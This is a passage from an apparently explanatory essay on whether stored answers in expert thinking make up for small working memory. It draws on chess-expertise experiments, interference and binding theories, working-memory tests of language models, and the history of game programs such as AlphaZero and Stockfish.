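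Economides and colleagues acknowledge that their trained players may not have been planning at the moment of choice. The players might have done the calculation at the end of each round and saved an updated value for the next, which would still be caching, but with a stored value revised every few seconds. Or they might have learned a trick, such as crediting the other first picture whenever a win followed a rare step, which would let them behave almost like planners without looking ahead. It's impossible to tell from the choices alone which of these happened.

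If practice did make planning easier, it loosened a human limit for this one game, as training does for people who memorise long strings of digits. Once planning took up less working memory, people relied less on stored values, as we would expect if they had been using those values to save effort.

### Memorising when looking takes longer

People can also save working memory by leaving information where it is and looking at it when they need it. Someone assembling a toy can memorise the instructions or keep going back to the leaflet. If the small size of working memory were the main consideration, people would go back to the leaflet whenever they could, even if that were slower. Psychologists call this idea the minimum memory hypothesis.

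Some evidence suggests that people avoid relying on working memory even when this slows them down. In an experiment by Ballard and colleagues in 1995, people copied a pattern of coloured blocks that stayed in full view. They often looked once to get a block's colour and again to get its position, which took three seconds, although taking in both at one glance took only 1.5 seconds. Gray, Sims and colleagues (2006), in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, doubt that people looked twice to spare their memory. The quick single glances came at the end of each pattern, when people had already seen the blocks several times and had probably half memorised them. Early in the pattern, a single glance might not have been faster.

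Gray and colleagues propose that people choose whatever mixture of looking and remembering takes the least time, with no special reluctance to use memory. They tested this with a similar copying task. Eight coloured blocks lay in a four-by-four grid behind a grey panel. The panel disappeared when the person moved the mouse onto it, but for some groups only after a delay. Six groups of students each had a different delay:

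| Delay before the pattern appeared (seconds) | Looks per pattern | Length of first look (seconds) | Blocks placed correctly after first look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The longer people had to wait, the more they memorised at each look. With the longest delay, 2.9 looks per pattern meant about nine seconds of waiting, and 5.6 looks would have meant about 18. In another experiment, people clicked a button to see the pattern, and they memorised more when the button was tiny and so took longer to hit. The time it took to get the information seems to have mattered, whatever caused the delay.

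This is a small-scale example of the break-even rule for looking things up. All six groups had the same kind of working memory, so capacity can't explain why one group memorised almost twice as much as another. Capacity may still have set an upper limit. Making the delay 16 times as long, from 0.2 to 3.2 seconds, added only about one block, and even the group with the longest wait memorised fewer than four.

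The delays alone don't rule out a mild preference for saving memory, so Gray and colleagues built a computer model that learned to finish each pattern as quickly as possible, given how long people take to memorise something and how soon they forget it. The model matched the students closely even though it had no such preference.

Saving time at each step can lead to worse results overall. Gray and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people programmed a simulated video recorder. Some had to click on a grey box to see each detail of the programme they wanted to record, such as its channel or start time. Others could see the details all the time, and a third group had to memorise them before starting. The group that memorised the details did best, and the group that had to click made the most errors. Those who had to click seem to have relied on half-learned details because remembering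 was a fraction of a second faster than moving the mouse.

Both of these tasks show that people adjust how much they memorise when the alternative becomes faster or slower by less than a second. But people in these tasks held information for seconds or minutes, while experts build up their stored patterns over years, so the experiments can't show that chess masters would store less if they had faster access to the same knowledge.

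### People with larger working memories

Comparing people with different working memory capacities is a weaker version of the missing experiment. Kool and colleagues cite evidence that people with more working memory plan more in games like the two-step task. This suggests that capacity matters as well as reward, though people with more working memory may differ in other ways.

Beilock and DeCaro (2007) found a similar pattern in mathematics when they asked people how they had solved arithmetic problems with several steps. People with larger working memories were more likely to work through the full calculation, while others took shortcuts. Under pressure to do well, people with larger working memories also turned to shortcuts, and their accuracy fell. Beilock and DeCaro then used problems for which a simple method worked best. Without pressure, people with smaller working memories did better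 on these than people with larger ones, because they were more likely to use the simple method. A shortcut isn't always a stored answer, but these results fit the view that people avoid demanding calculations when they have less working memory available.

Studies of skilled performance are harder to reconcile with the idea that working memory and stored knowledge are simply substitutes. If they were, the most practised people should hardly need a large working memory, and people with large working memories should gain less from practice. Meinz and Hambrick (2010) tested pianists, from novices to experts, on sight-reading (playing music they hadn't seen before). Deliberate practice accounted for nearly half of the variation in how well they played. A larger working memory gave a further advantage, which practice didn't appear to reduce. Hambrick and Engle (2002) found much the same in people's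 memory for baseball broadcasts. Knowledge of the game mattered most, but working memory helped even those who knew a great deal.

People with larger working memories benefited from knowledge as well as from capacity. Similarly, in chess, stored patterns make looking ahead more productive. But the people compared were all within the ordinary human range, so the result can't show how a pianist would read music with room for a hundred items in working memory.

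### A familiar answer with time to spare

The experiments described so far changed how hard planning was, or compared people who found it more or less hard. Bilalić and his colleagues instead gave experts as much time as they liked and observed whether they went beyond the first answer that came to mind.

In *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed 34 strong chess players a position with two winning lines. One was smothered mate, a famous sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen and then checkmates with a knight. It took five moves, while a less familiar line took three. The researchers asked the players to find the shortest win and gave them unlimited time. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one piece moved, so that smothered mate no longer worked but the shorter win did. Some weaker players saw only this second position.

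| Players | Found the short win with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Strong amateurs (Class A) | – | 63% |
| Club players (Class B) | – | 13% |
| Average players (Class C) | – | 0% |

When a chess position had both a familiar win and a shorter one, candidate masters did as badly as average players who had no familiar solution to distract them. All of the candidate masters found the shorter win when it was the only one. Psychologists call this interference the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. Other experts expected a much weaker effect, guessing that 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter win when both were available.

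All the players noticed smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win, but those who didn't find it gave up after eight or nine seconds. When smothered mate was blocked, international masters needed 23 seconds on average to find the shorter win, and candidate masters needed two minutes. Unlimited time made little difference because the players, once they had a good answer, chose to stop long before most of them could have expected to find a better one.

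The players also used those few seconds less productively than they thought. In a companion study, *Why good thoughts block better ones*, the same researchers tracked the eye movements of another group of candidate masters. These players said they were looking for a shorter win, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for smothered mate. The effect persisted even after smothered mate was blocked. In their review, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić and colleagues report that players who had already seen the position with both wins then took 78 seconds to find the short one, compared with 37 seconds for comparable players who had not seen the position before.

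Experts rely less on a stored answer when it leads to disaster. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) made the familiar move a blunder, and all of their experts avoided it. Checking the move showed them that something was wrong, whereas checking a five-move checkmate reveals no problem because it wins the game.

The grandmasters avoided the trap in about seven seconds. They spent no longer looking than the players who failed, so greater patience can't explain their success. Bilalić and colleagues think that grandmasters have also stored the less familiar pattern well enough for it to come to mind soon after the first, which would make additional stored knowledge the best protection against a misleading stored answer.

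### Which meaning of "cause" fits

None of these experiments can test whether human limits made people start caching, because every participant had grown up with an ordinary human brain.

Some evidence suggests that caching would fade if the limits were lifted, but it is incomplete. People relied more on habit when digits filled their working memory, and less when practice had made planning easier or when planning earned them more. They memorised less when they could look things up quickly. These results suggest that people choose between recalling a stored answer and working out a new one partly by comparing the time and effort each takes with the reward it brings. Working memory affects that comparison, but so do time and reward, and Gray and colleagues could explain their results with time alone.

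The chess players show why people may keep relying on stored answers even after the limit that encouraged this is loosened. A stored answer affects how long a person keeps thinking and where they look, so someone given plenty of time may never use the extra time. An AI system with more inference compute may likewise not use it on questions that already seem settled. A developer could require the system to keep searching, as the experimenters could have required the candidate masters to look for two minutes, but it might still search mainly around its first idea.

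Nobody has greatly enlarged an expert's working memory. Remembering digits used up some of it for a few seconds, and practice freed some of it for a single game. A real test would be to give a chess master room for forty chunks instead of four and see, after a few years, whether the master still relied on familiar patterns. Without that experiment, conclusions about a mind with far more working memory depend on extrapolating from small changes within the human range.

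## Whether working-memory limits are peculiar to brains

The argument that AI systems need stored answers less than people do is based on the assumption that human working memory is small for biological reasons. Some psychologists and neuroscientists think the limit comes from the way any flexible learner represents the world. If they are right, an artificial network could have a similar limit however much computer memory it has.

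Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, point out that brains have plenty of capacity for some things. The visual system combines hundreds of features into an object at once, and people can easily walk while talking. Yet nobody can do a hard sum in their head while planning a shopping list. They argue that this limit exists because brains use the same neurons for many purposes.

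### Why shared units interfere

A neural network, biological or artificial, represents something as a pattern of activity across its units, which are neurons or their artificial counterparts. When two tasks use the same units for the same information, they share a representation. Sharing speeds up learning, because what the network learns about words for one task is immediately available for another. It also helps the network handle new cases. But a set of units can hold only one pattern at a time, so tasks that need different patterns in the same units disrupt each other.

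Musslick and Cohen give an example in which two tasks interfere although they seem to have nothing in common:

1. A network learns to name the ink colour of a printed word, and also to read the word aloud. Both tasks end in speech.
2. It then has to learn to press a different button for each word. The quickest way is to connect its existing representation of words to the buttons.
3. Now it has to name the ink colour and press the button for the word at the same time. Naming uses the units for colours and speech, and pressing uses those for words and buttons.
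4. Since words and speech are both active, the old link between them becomes active too. If the word "green" appears in red ink, "green" competes with "red" as the spoken answer.

The network could avoid this conflict by learning a second representation of words just for the buttons, but that would take longer. Musslick and Cohen think brains favour shared representations, which are quicker to learn, and then prevent conflicts by doing one thing at a time. In the simulations and mathematical analyses they review, even a modest amount of sharing drastically reduced the number of tasks a network could do at once.

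People who practise two tasks together get better at combining them, and brain imaging links this improvement to more separate representations of the two tasks. Tasks may therefore become automatic partly because practice gives them their own units.

### Two objects with two features each

Working memory runs into the same difficulty when it holds several objects. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, green, circle and triangle, and it sees a red circle and a green triangle. All four units become active. A green circle and a red triangle would activate the same four, so the network can tell which features are present but not which belong together. Psychologists call this the binding problem. A network with a unit for each combination doesn't have it:

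| Objects in view | Active units, with one per feature | Active units, with one per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle, green triangle | red, green, circle, triangle | red circle, green triangle |
| Green circle, red triangle | red, green, circle, triangle | green circle, red triangle |

The confusion grows quickly with the number of objects. If every object has a different colour and a different shape, there are two ways to match colours to shapes with two objects, 24 with four and 120 with five.

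A compositional code has one unit per feature, and a conjunctive code has one per combination of features. Conjunctive codes avoid mix-ups but need many more units. For ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions, a compositional code needs 30 units and a conjunctive one needs 1,000. A network with a conjunctive code would also have to learn each combination separately, and would have no unit for a purple star until it had encountered one. A learner that has to handle new combinations therefore needs compositional codes.

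A network can get around the binding problem by attending to one object at a time, which is slow, or by forming temporary links between the features of each object. Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue in *No Coincidence, George* that temporary links solve only part of the problem, because a learner that generalises well gives similar things similar codes. Similar codes for red and orange make it easy to infer from poisonous red berries that orange ones may be poisonous too, but they also make the two colours easier to confuse.

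If each colour has a code of 1,000 bits, and 1,000 colours lie evenly spaced along a line from one extreme to the other, the codes of neighbouring colours differ by:

1,000 / (1,000 − 1) ≈ 1 bit

One wrong bit can then turn a colour into its neighbour. Unrelated codes of the same length would typically differ in about half their bits, so a few errors would not make one colour look like another.

Frankland and colleagues simulated this tradeoff with 65,536 items, each combining two features that could each take 256 values. They joined the two features of each item, so the program did not have to bind them. In one test, the program judged which of two items was more like a third, and in the other it picked out a particular item from a set. When the codes for different items hardly resembled one another, the program could identify an item among 256, which takes 8 bits of information. As the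 codes became more alike, its similarity judgements improved up to a point, but identification fell towards a limit of about 3 bits, enough to tell eight items apart, however large the set was.

The tradeoff appears only if the codes contain some random error, but a tiny amount is enough. An earlier version of the simulation included no deliberate error, and the computer's rounding produced the tradeoff.

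Their second model, a neural network with codes based on recordings from brain cells, remembered three or four coloured squares almost perfectly and then got rapidly worse, as people do. This is weaker evidence that AI systems must have the same limit, because Frankland and colleagues kept the length of the codes fixed and accept that longer codes could make up for the similarity. This kind of memory network can also hold more patterns if it has more units. Their theory is a good reason to expect a tradeoff in any learner, but the number of items at which it takes effect depends on resources that a developer can increase.

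The theory could also explain chunks. Repeated exposure gives a familiar combination such as FBI its own conjunctive code, which is hard to confuse with others. Chunking would then prevent mix-ups as well as save places in a small store.

### Whether learning itself is the bottleneck

In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025) tried to separate the effects of learning from those of anatomy. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to keep track of symbols. A transformer has access to everything in its input, so it had no fixed limit on what it could store. They varied how many symbols it had to maintain at once while keeping the task otherwise equally complex. The network had more difficulty learning the task when it had to maintain more symbols.

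Sathe and colleagues suggest that human working-memory limits may have arisen from a similar bottleneck in learning. But a task that is hard to learn may be easy once learned. The simulation makes it plausible that a learner will settle for a small working memory, but doesn't show that it has to.

### Decay, resources and energy

Other theories trace the human limit to the physical properties of neurons. Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks (2026), in *Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory*, model items as groups of neurons that fire in turn. Each burst temporarily strengthens the connections within a group, and the group has to fire again before this strengthening fades. If the strengthening lasted one second and each burst took a quarter of a second, for example, only four groups could stay active. When Zhong and colleagues loaded six items into their simulation, four remained in memory.

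Their model leaves out any overlap between the groups, so it produces a limit of four without shared representations. It also explains chunking differently. A short pause after the third item activated a separate group of neurons that temporarily silenced the first three, and the network could then recover all six items, three at a time. With several levels of chunks, the maximum is:

M = 2^(C − 1)

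C is the basic capacity, so a capacity of four allows eight items.

In a third family of theories, people divide a limited resource among the items they remember, so each additional item makes memory of the others less precise. The limit may come from energy, since more precise codes may take more energy to maintain.

Experiments on people can distinguish between some of these accounts. If overlap causes the limit, four similar colours should be harder to remember than four very different ones after the same delay. If decay causes it, memory should get worse during an empty delay even when the items are very different. Loss of precision is less informative, because the model of Frankland and colleagues also loses precision as it holds more items, even though it has no energy budget.

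The text in a transformer's input doesn't fade while the model works, so decay can't explain any limit on its working memory. If transformers make the same kinds of mistakes as people, overlap is enough to produce such a limit, though the human limit could still have a different cause.

### Remembering letters

Psychologists often measure working memory with the n-back task. People see one letter after another and say whether each matches the letter a fixed number of places earlier, such as two or three. The task gets much harder as that number grows. People most often make mistakes on lures, which are letters that match one close to the correct position but not in it.

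Early results on language models were hard to interpret. One study gave the task to GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and put its capacity at about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, replied that the model might have misunderstood the task. They found that weak models answered as if the instructions had specified a different distance, and that GPT-3.5 tended to start correctly and then drift.

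Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, checked for this problem in 15 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The answers best fitted a wrong distance in only 14 of 90 cases, all from small models at four or more back. Performance still fell steeply. At two back, the typical model wrongly accepted 79 per cent of lures next to the correct position, but only 4 per cent of other letters that didn't match.

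A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to take information from earlier positions in the text. Gong tested whether errors came from attention to the wrong letter, and found that the models usually had the information they needed but failed to use it. When models missed a true match, the parts of the network that contributed most to the task had usually attended to the right letter. They had attended elsewhere in 16 per cent of these cases at two back, and in less than 10 per cent at three and four back. When models mistook a lure for a match, attention was usually on the lure, but the network's internal activity still showed that the match was at the wrong distance. At two back, a simple classifier could detect this from the activity in 95 per cent of cases.

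Gong then partly erased the identity of every earlier letter except the correct one. The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, as a sensitivity score on which guessing earns zero:

| Distance | Unaltered model | Other letters partly erased |
|---|---|---|
| Two back | 2.42 | 2.88 |
| Three back | 1.60 | 3.38 |
| Four back | 1.29 | 2.05 |

Erasing the other letters raised the score in 42 of 43 comparisons across all the models, with a median gain of 0.60. Sharpening the model's attention raised it by only 0.05. The effect of erasure is good evidence that the other letters were interfering, but erasure isn't a practical remedy because the experimenter has to know which letter is right.

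Transformers don't necessarily have this limit. Gong trained small two-layer ones only on the n-back task, and the best kind scored above 6 at every distance from one to six. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) also found that a two-layer transformer can learn such tasks perfectly. But the varied set of general-purpose language models they tested showed interference much like people's.

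We would expect this contrast if interference came with generality, because a network trained for one task can work without codes that are shared across many. But the contrast could also arise because the training of general-purpose models did little to reward skill at this task. A better test would be to train one of these models until it did well at n-back, and then check whether it had become worse at generalising to other tasks.

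### Context length and usable context

A language model's context length, the amount of text it can take in at once, resembles working memory. Developers can extend it by paying for more computer memory and computing, but a model may be unable to use everything in its context reliably.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with values that keep changing, like a patient's blood pressure in a hospital record. Models read a stream of updates to 46 such entries and then had to give the latest value of each. The number of updates per entry ranged from 3 to 400, and accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Most mistakes were old values of the right entry, but under very heavy loads the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

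Longer input alone doesn't explain the decline. In another test, Wang and Sun kept the number of entries and updates the same and changed only how many entries the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when reporting two entries, but its accuracy fell below 5 per cent when reporting 46. The longer answer needed for 46 entries may have contributed to the drop. Across 30 open models, resistance to interference increased with model size but not with context length.

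Telling the models to forget earlier values hardly helped, and the errors then clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. The models improved more with an inserted fake exchange in which they seemed to have already answered a question about the earlier values. With this exchange, Gemini Flash 2.0 did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025, and Gong's models were far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current systems can do. They also found that a model with a longer context does not necessarily resist interference better, and this finding is likely to stay relevant longer than the scores.

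The resemblance to people is also incomplete. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 language models, and in all of them earlier information disrupted memory for later information more than the reverse. In people, the opposite is usually true. Interference may limit both people and language models but work differently in each.

### Mixing up objects in pictures

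Models that work with images and text make mistakes like those in the example of the circle and the triangle. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) found that models of the time could describe complex pictures but failed at counting objects, locating them and making simple visual analogies. They traced these failures to the binding problem. According to Frankland and colleagues, the models' limits were as tight as those of people who see a display only at a glance.

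More recent work has looked inside such models. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) found that the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, strayed mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target. If the target were a red circle, a red triangle would thus draw more attention than a blue square. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) measured how much binding information survives in a vision model's single summary of a whole image, and found that less than half did when the image contained several objects.

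More training on crowded pictures might remove these errors. Campbell and colleagues expect that it would do so by replacing compositional codes with conjunctive ones, which would make the model worse at handling new combinations. This prediction follows from their theory, but they don't report an experiment that confirms it. Musslick and Cohen describe the same tradeoff in people, who can practise two tasks until they no longer interfere with each other, but what they learn is useful only for those tasks.

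### How many steps a model can take in a row

A transformer is also limited in how many steps it can take in a row, about 200 per token for the typical model in the earlier comparison with neurons. A longer text adds parallel work but no more steps in a row, because each layer processes all positions in the text at once.

Tracking a ball under one of three cups through a written list of 1,024 swaps between the cups, one swap at a time, takes 1,024 steps, which is more than the model has. The model could instead work out the joint effect of each pair of neighbouring swaps, then of each pair of those results, and so on. This shortcut needs only ten rounds, since 2^10 = 1,024, but the first round produces 512 intermediate results that the model has to keep apart. It therefore takes fewer steps in sequence but involves many similar items at once, which is when interference does most harm. When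 each result determines what to do next, there may be no shortcut.

Writing out the reasoning gets past this limit. After each swap, the model writes down where the ball is, and what it has written becomes part of the input for the next token. The model can then start again from the bottom layer with that result in hand. The number of steps available in a row becomes roughly:

steps per token × tokens written

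At 200 steps per token, a model that writes 1,024 tokens takes 204,800 steps. Each step is also easier, because the model needs only the ball's current position and the next swap. This is why a reasoning model can solve problems that the same network couldn't solve in a single pass.

Written reasoning is less certain to help with interference. The model still has to find the latest position among hundreds of earlier ones in its own notes, much as it had to find the latest value in Wang and Sun's test. They compared four reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, and in three of these pairs the reasoning model did no better. The reasoning models also ran out of room to write when each entry had more than about 100 updates.

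### Whether interference creates pressure to chunk

If similar items interfere, a network can benefit from giving familiar combinations their own codes, even when it has plenty of room to store the parts. Frankland and colleagues cite evidence that transformers do something like this. Associations that were frequent and stable in the training data were stored in the network's parameters, while the network inferred rare or changing ones from the input text.

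This evidence doesn't show that interference was the cause. Under the break-even rule, frequent and stable associations are the most worth storing, so a network without interference might store the same ones. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could keep a pattern's frequency constant and vary how easily a model confuses its parts. If interference creates pressure to chunk, the model should form a dedicated code sooner when the parts are easy to confuse.

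Outside notes can help if they reduce the number of items the model has to keep apart at once. In Wang and Sun's hardest test, the input contained 46 × 400 = 18,400 values, of which only 46 were current. A short program could read the stream, overwrite each old value when a new one arrived, and give the model only the 46 current values. Notes that accumulate in the same context could make the problem worse, because the model could confuse outdated notes with current ones.

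Extra computation at inference helps when the model uses it to process items one at a time, as a person does when looking at each object in turn. It helps less when the model only rereads the same crowded context. A developer can also train a larger model, which is likely to resist interference better.

All these remedies use time or computing, so they add to t, the effort of working out an answer afresh in the break-even rule. Interference therefore gives an AI system more reason to store familiar patterns than it would have with a perfect working memory. But the developer can choose between storing more patterns and using one of these remedies, whereas a chess player who wants to hold more of the board in mind has little choice but to learn more chunks.

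## What game-playing programs do with abundant computing

A chess program holds the whole board exactly and can keep millions of imagined positions without confusing them, while a human player has to fit a position into four or five places in working memory. Programs have also been able to examine more positions with each generation of hardware. They are therefore the closest substitute for an experiment nobody can run on chess masters, which is to remove their memory limits. If stored judgement mainly makes up for human limits, game programs should have come to depend on it less as computing power grew.

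### Deep Blue's stored knowledge

Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, is the standard example of winning by calculation, examining between 100 and 200 million positions a second. It also stored a lot of chess knowledge, which its builders Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu described in 2002. Its evaluation function recognised roughly 8,000 patterns. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand, and once a game left the book, the machine could use statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games. It also had tables of perfect play for endings with five or fewer pieces.

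Deep Blue's opening book and endgame tables stored exact answers. Its evaluation function worked in new positions, as a master's judgement does, and the machine needed it for every line that it couldn't search to the end. But people supplied most of this knowledge, so Deep Blue mainly shows what its builders thought worth storing, and programs that learn for themselves are a better test.

### How AlphaGo Zero stores what it works out

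AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules and random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle that turns deliberation into stored judgement:

1. A neural network reads the board. It gives each move a probability and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search plays out 1,600 imagined lines, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At the end of each line the network judges the new position, and the program adds that judgement to its running average for every move along the line.
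3. The program counts how often the search tried each move and uses the counts to choose what to play. They usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do.
4. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards those counts, and its estimates towards the actual result. The next search starts from the improved network.

Stored judgement also steers the search. At each point in an imagined line, the program follows the move with the highest value of:

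Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average judgement of the positions the move has led to so far, P is the probability the network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose two moves have the same Q. One has a P of 0.4 and nine tries, which gives 0.4 / 10 = 0.04. The other has a P of 0.1 and one try, which gives 0.1 / 2 = 0.05, so the search looks at the second move next. The search tries moves with a high P most often, but it eventually tries neglected moves too.

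This is the kind of caching that matters for expertise, because the program deliberates, stores a general version of the result, and starts its next deliberation from there. After 40 days and 29 million games of training, the researchers compared the network alone, which played its most probable move without searching, with the full program and its predecessors. The programs that searched had five seconds per move.

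| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched with the help of 176 graphics processors. Five seconds of search added 2,130 rating points. If the rating formula held over so wide a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The program still benefited from deliberation after all that training, but the search was only that strong because the network guided it.

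### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind then applied the same method to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go in a program called AlphaZero. Its chess opponent was Stockfish, a free program that at the time worked much as Deep Blue had, with a very fast search and an evaluation function that people had written and tuned. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. An earlier paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), gives search speeds in a similar ratio, 80,000 and 70 million positions a second.

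AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it was examining about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of its time, according to chess24. VentureBeat quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as guessing that a human grandmaster looks at about 100 positions for each decision. AlphaZero would look at 3.6 million in a minute, so although it was far more selective than Stockfish, it still searched far more positions than any person could.

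But AlphaZero used more computing during play than the count of positions suggests. It ran on four specialised AI chips, and its large network did much more arithmetic on each position than Stockfish's formula did. It used that computing to judge fewer positions better. Before the match, 5,000 chips of the same kind had generated its training games for about nine hours, which is as much chip time as 11,000 hours of play on the match machine. That much training wouldn't be worthwhile for one good game, but it makes sense when spread over many.

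Exact stored answers mattered less for AlphaZero than for Deep Blue. AlphaZero used no opening book, and it beat a version of Stockfish that had a strong one. Its evaluation of a position also depended more on context than a hand-written formula's does. In several games it gave up pieces for a long-term advantage, which a formula with fixed piece values tends to discourage.

### Chess without search

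To test how far stored judgement can go by itself, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a network to reproduce the results of Stockfish's search without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second each. This produced 15.3 billion judgements and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict these judgements. To play, the largest one estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest chance, without looking at any replies.

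The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against people. It can't have done this by remembering positions, because almost every game soon reaches one that nobody has played before. The network also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 test puzzles, only 1.33 per cent of which began from a position in the training data.

Against other programs, however, its rating was only 2,299, while the version of Stockfish used to train it scored 2,713. The researchers suggest that people resign lost games that a program would continue, that the ratings of people and programs on Lichess may not be comparable, and that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. The network received only the current position as input, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. In overwhelming positions, it rated many moves as equally winning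 and sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. The researchers fixed this by having Stockfish choose among the network's top moves once the win was practically certain, so the rating of 2,895 involved some search.

By 2026, Chessformer was the strongest network for play without search. It is a transformer designed around the geometry of the board, and the open project Leela Chess Zero trained it on the results of the project's own searches. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) rate such networks at up to human master level and think the evidence does not support calling them grandmasters. The ratings come from fast online games, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits. When Miłosz and colleagues trained Chessformer further by having it play itself without search, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, but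 its playing strength hardly changed. A version trained only on puzzles solved more of them but lost roughly 260 rating points, so skill at finding a single brilliant move is a poor measure of overall stored judgement.

Leela itself uses the network together with search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, found that the new design added more than 100 points to Leela's strength and led to tournament wins over Stockfish. An April 2026 rating list cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) puts Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444, on a different scale from the Lichess ratings. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network that reached 1,658 without search and, on the same scale, 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move. All the leading chess programs use both search and learned judgement.

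### Better judgement with more time to think

The prediction to test was that G(C), the advantage of good stored judgement when both players have the same inference compute C, shrinks as C grows. Stockfish's history provides an unusually clean comparison. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, its developers added a small neural network to judge positions in August 2020. They trained it on millions of positions, using evaluations produced by searches of moderate depth. After a typical move, the program recomputes only part of the network, so an ordinary processor can run it fast enough for Stockfish's search.

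The developers played the new version against the old one at two speeds. In the slower test, both sides had twice as much time and eight processor threads instead of one, which gave them up to 16 times as much computing per move.

| Result for the neural version | Fast games, one thread | Slower games, eight threads |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 24,193 | 12,756 |
| Lost | 8,543 | 2,677 |
| Drawn | 27,264 | 24,567 |
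| Advantage in Elo points | 93 | 89 |
| Share of decisive games won | 74% | 83% |

The advantage of better judgement, measured in Elo points, stayed almost the same with sixteen times the computing. Draws became more common, which normally shrinks rating differences, but the neural version won a larger share of the games that weren't drawn. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more search makes judgement unimportant. However, the extra computing adds only a turn or two of depth, so the test covers a narrow range.

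A tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs gives some support to the opposite result. They included AlphaZero and Leela, whose network was considerably better, in three forms:

| How the program chose a move | AlphaZero | Leela | Leela's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable move according to the network | 1,777 | 2,292 | 515 |
| Best estimated chance of winning | 1,992 | 2,418 | 426 |
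| Search with 400 imagined lines | 2,470 | 2,858 | 388 |

G does shrink here, with Leela's expected score against AlphaZero falling from about 95 per cent without search to about 90 per cent with it. The first steps of deliberation apparently catch some mistakes that a better network wouldn't have made. But the two networks differ in size, so equal numbers of imagined lines don't require equal computing. Leela also still has a very large advantage at 90 per cent. Neither comparison resembles the strong version of the prediction, in which a program with poor judgement nearly catches up.

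Stockfish's developers later removed the hand-written evaluation completely in version 16.1. By January 2026, version 18 could search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, and its training process could use more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. For version 19, released in September 2026, the developers used hundreds of billions. Stockfish, the program that searches fastest, now draws on far more training data than it did in 2020, even though its developers could have left the evaluation alone and relied on faster processors.

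### Training or thinking in Hex

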